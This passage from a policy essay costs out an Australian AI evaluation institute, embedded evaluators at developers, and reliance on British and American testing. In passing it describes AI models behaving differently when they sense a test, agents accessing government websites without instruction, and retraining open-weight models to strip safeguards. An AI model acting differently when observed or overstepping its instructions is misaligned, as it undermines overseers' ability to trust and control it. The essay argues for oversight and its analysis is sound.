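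Developers have a reason to cooperate with a well-funded institute, because it offers expert testing they might otherwise have to buy. This is probably part of why Britain could test Mythos Preview in April while Australia received only briefings. But more money would not have stopped the US administration from asking companies to hold back new models from British testers, and that request may be why the testers reportedly did not get Mythos 5.1 before its release.

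Pearls and Irritations recommends spending up to A$100 million a year on the Australian institute, which would be close to the British level and about 0.014% of a federal budget of A$735 billion. Australia can easily afford this, but the institute could not use the money well straight away. Britain founded its institute in 2023 and needed time and considerable prestige to staff it. Raising the Australian institute's budget over three or four years would give it time to recruit capable staff.

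### What one evaluation team would cost

A regulator could start with something much smaller. The prices below are assumptions, not supplier quotes, and readers with better figures can substitute them.

Suppose each attempt at a task costs A$50 in model usage. Ten attempts at each of 200 tasks cost A$100,000. Evaluators then choose the 20 most worrying tasks and make 300 more attempts at each, to catch rare behaviour, which costs another A$300,000. Testing one model therefore costs A$400,000, apart from salaries.

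| Item | Assumption | Cost for one year (A$ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Technical staff | 10 people at A$300,000 each, with overheads | 3.0 |
| Other staff | A manager, a lawyer and a security officer at A$200,000 each | 0.6 |
| Test runs | 4 models at A$400,000 each | 1.6 |
| Outside specialists | Part-time biologists, chemists and hackers | 0.4 |
| Secure computers and offices | Small secure laboratory | 0.4 |
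| **Total** | | **6.0** |

The institute could pay for this team from its A$8.8 million a year, but the team would use 68% of the money, leaving A$2.8 million for the other three teams to share.

Four models is a small number, since Anthropic alone introduced that many between April and September 2026 (Mythos Preview, Mythos 5, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.1). If the team tested 12 models a year, the test runs would cost A$4.8 million and bring the total to A$9.2 million, more than the institute's annual budget. Ten people would also struggle to test a new model every month.

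Salaries could also change the calculation. If good evaluators cost A$500,000 each because developers also want to hire them, the original four-model programme would cost A$8 million. The department plans to recruit through ordinary public service procedures, which are not designed to compete with OpenAI on pay. It would have to rely on people who wanted the work for other reasons, including early access to models. Recruiting them would be harder if developers refused that access.

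A developer might offer free use of its model for testing, which would save the institute A$1.6 million at these prices. But the developer could then limit the number of runs, which would reduce the chance of finding rare behaviour. Australian law should require developers to provide enough free usage for a proper test, or the institute should pay for it.

The institute needs its own processors mainly for open-weight models, because closed models run on the developer's machines. Evaluators may want to retrain an open-weight model to see how easily somebody could remove its safeguards. The team does not need a national supercomputer. The Australian Academy of Science's *Submission* to the parliamentary inquiry proposes A$200 million a year for high-performance computing, but chiefly for research.

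The committee suggests that large AI projects might set aside some computing power for public purposes. The Australian Academy of Science welcomed the idea, but complained in *Australia must leverage the benefits of the AI boom* that recognising a need "isn't the same as meeting it". A modest part of any reserved capacity would be plenty for the institute. A contract should guarantee the regulator's share, so that a data centre's owner could not withdraw it during an investigation of a tenant.

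The A$6 million pays for competent testing of a few models. It doesn't cover investigators, enforcement lawyers or emergency staff, so the new regulator would need a separate budget.

### Evaluators inside the companies

The embedded evaluators that the Australian committee recommends could, with employee-like access, watch a model during training and see how staff used it internally, long before a finished version reached an outside tester. They could also read records of the model's ordinary work, where it is less likely to behave as if it were being tested.

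Embedded evaluators would be of limited use if they could report their findings only to the company. In its October letter to the prime minister, the committee proposed requiring experts with access to company systems to report risks and incidents to the government, according to UA.News' *Australian committee recommends oversight of AI companies*. Former employees told British MPs that contractual restrictions and financial pressures discourage staff from raising concerns. The reporting requirement would help with this problem, and evaluators on a government salary would also have no company shares to lose.

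Such evaluators might still grow too sympathetic to the developer's staff they see every day, or hope to work for the company later. Short postings and a waiting period before they could join a developer would help, though both would make recruitment harder. The government should choose the evaluators, not the company, even if a levy on developers funds their work.

Placing two evaluators at each of three American developers would cost Australia A$3 million a year, assuming A$500,000 per person including the cost of living in San Francisco. Adding the small testing team would bring the total to A$9 million, slightly more than the institute's whole budget.

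American export law is a more serious obstacle than the cost. The June 2026 order barred Anthropic's own foreign employees from its newest models. An Australian official at Anthropic's offices would also have been a foreign national, so "employee-like access" could have meant no access. An American evaluator could have continued the work for Australia, but American authorities could more easily have forbidden an American to share the results.

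These obstacles make the committee's alternative for laboratories abroad, relying on the international network of AI safety institutes, more attractive.

### Borrowing foreign evaluations

Australia has good reason to use other countries' evaluations of AI models. A model that can find flaws in hospital software in London can also do so in Sydney, and Australia gains little by paying to test for this again. Developers also prefer one thorough evaluation to ten similar ones. Australia's medicines regulator already uses assessments by trusted regulators abroad while making its own decision on each drug.

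The comparison with medicines is imperfect because a foreign medicines regulator can refuse to approve a drug until the manufacturer supplies the data, while the British AI institute has no such power. Australia could therefore rely on an evaluation that omitted whatever the developer had declined to show. Foreign testers will also spend little time on Australian systems. They might establish that an agent tends to access government websites without being told to, but would have no particular reason to check Medicare's.

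If Australia relied on the American testing body, it might not be told about the flaws that body finds. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, may well see American models before any foreign institute does. It belongs to the Commerce Department, which also issued the June export order. If CAISI told the Australian government about a dangerous flaw, Australia could use the finding to penalize an American company. An administration that opposes foreign regulation would have an obvious reason to withhold it.

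CAISI could hurt Australia without falsifying anything, by delaying a report or sharing only a summary that left out the failed tests. American officials might have legitimate reasons for doing either, since details of a model's hacking abilities can help attackers. Australian officials would have trouble telling whether information had been held back for safety or to obstruct them.

Piper Alderman reports that the Australian committee recommends both aligning with international standards where appropriate and strengthening Australian capability. Australia will need some capability of its own to use international standards safely.

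Australia could sensibly rely on foreign results for most tests and repeat a few itself. DSIT describes Inspect, the British institute's testing software, as an international reference point for AI evaluations. It is open source, so Australian evaluators could use it without asking Britain. If they repeated a tenth of the foreign tests on each model once it was on sale, this would cost A$40,000 a model at the earlier prices, or A$480,000 for 12 models a year. Running all the tests in Australia would cost A$4.8 million a year.

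These checks would catch careless work and some selective reporting. They would not replace testing before release, and they would be less effective at detecting dangerous abilities that appear only in a version without safeguards. Australia could save its own more expensive tests for models that produced surprising results and for agents likely to use Australian government systems.

The law should also make the developer, rather than a foreign institute, responsible for supplying an evaluation. If the British or American institute did not share its results by a fixed deadline, the company would have to commission an independent evaluation and give Australia the full report. An American export order could still bar the company from handing over some technical details. The company would then have to tell Australia what it was withholding and on whose orders, a disclosure Australia could not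 demand from CAISI.
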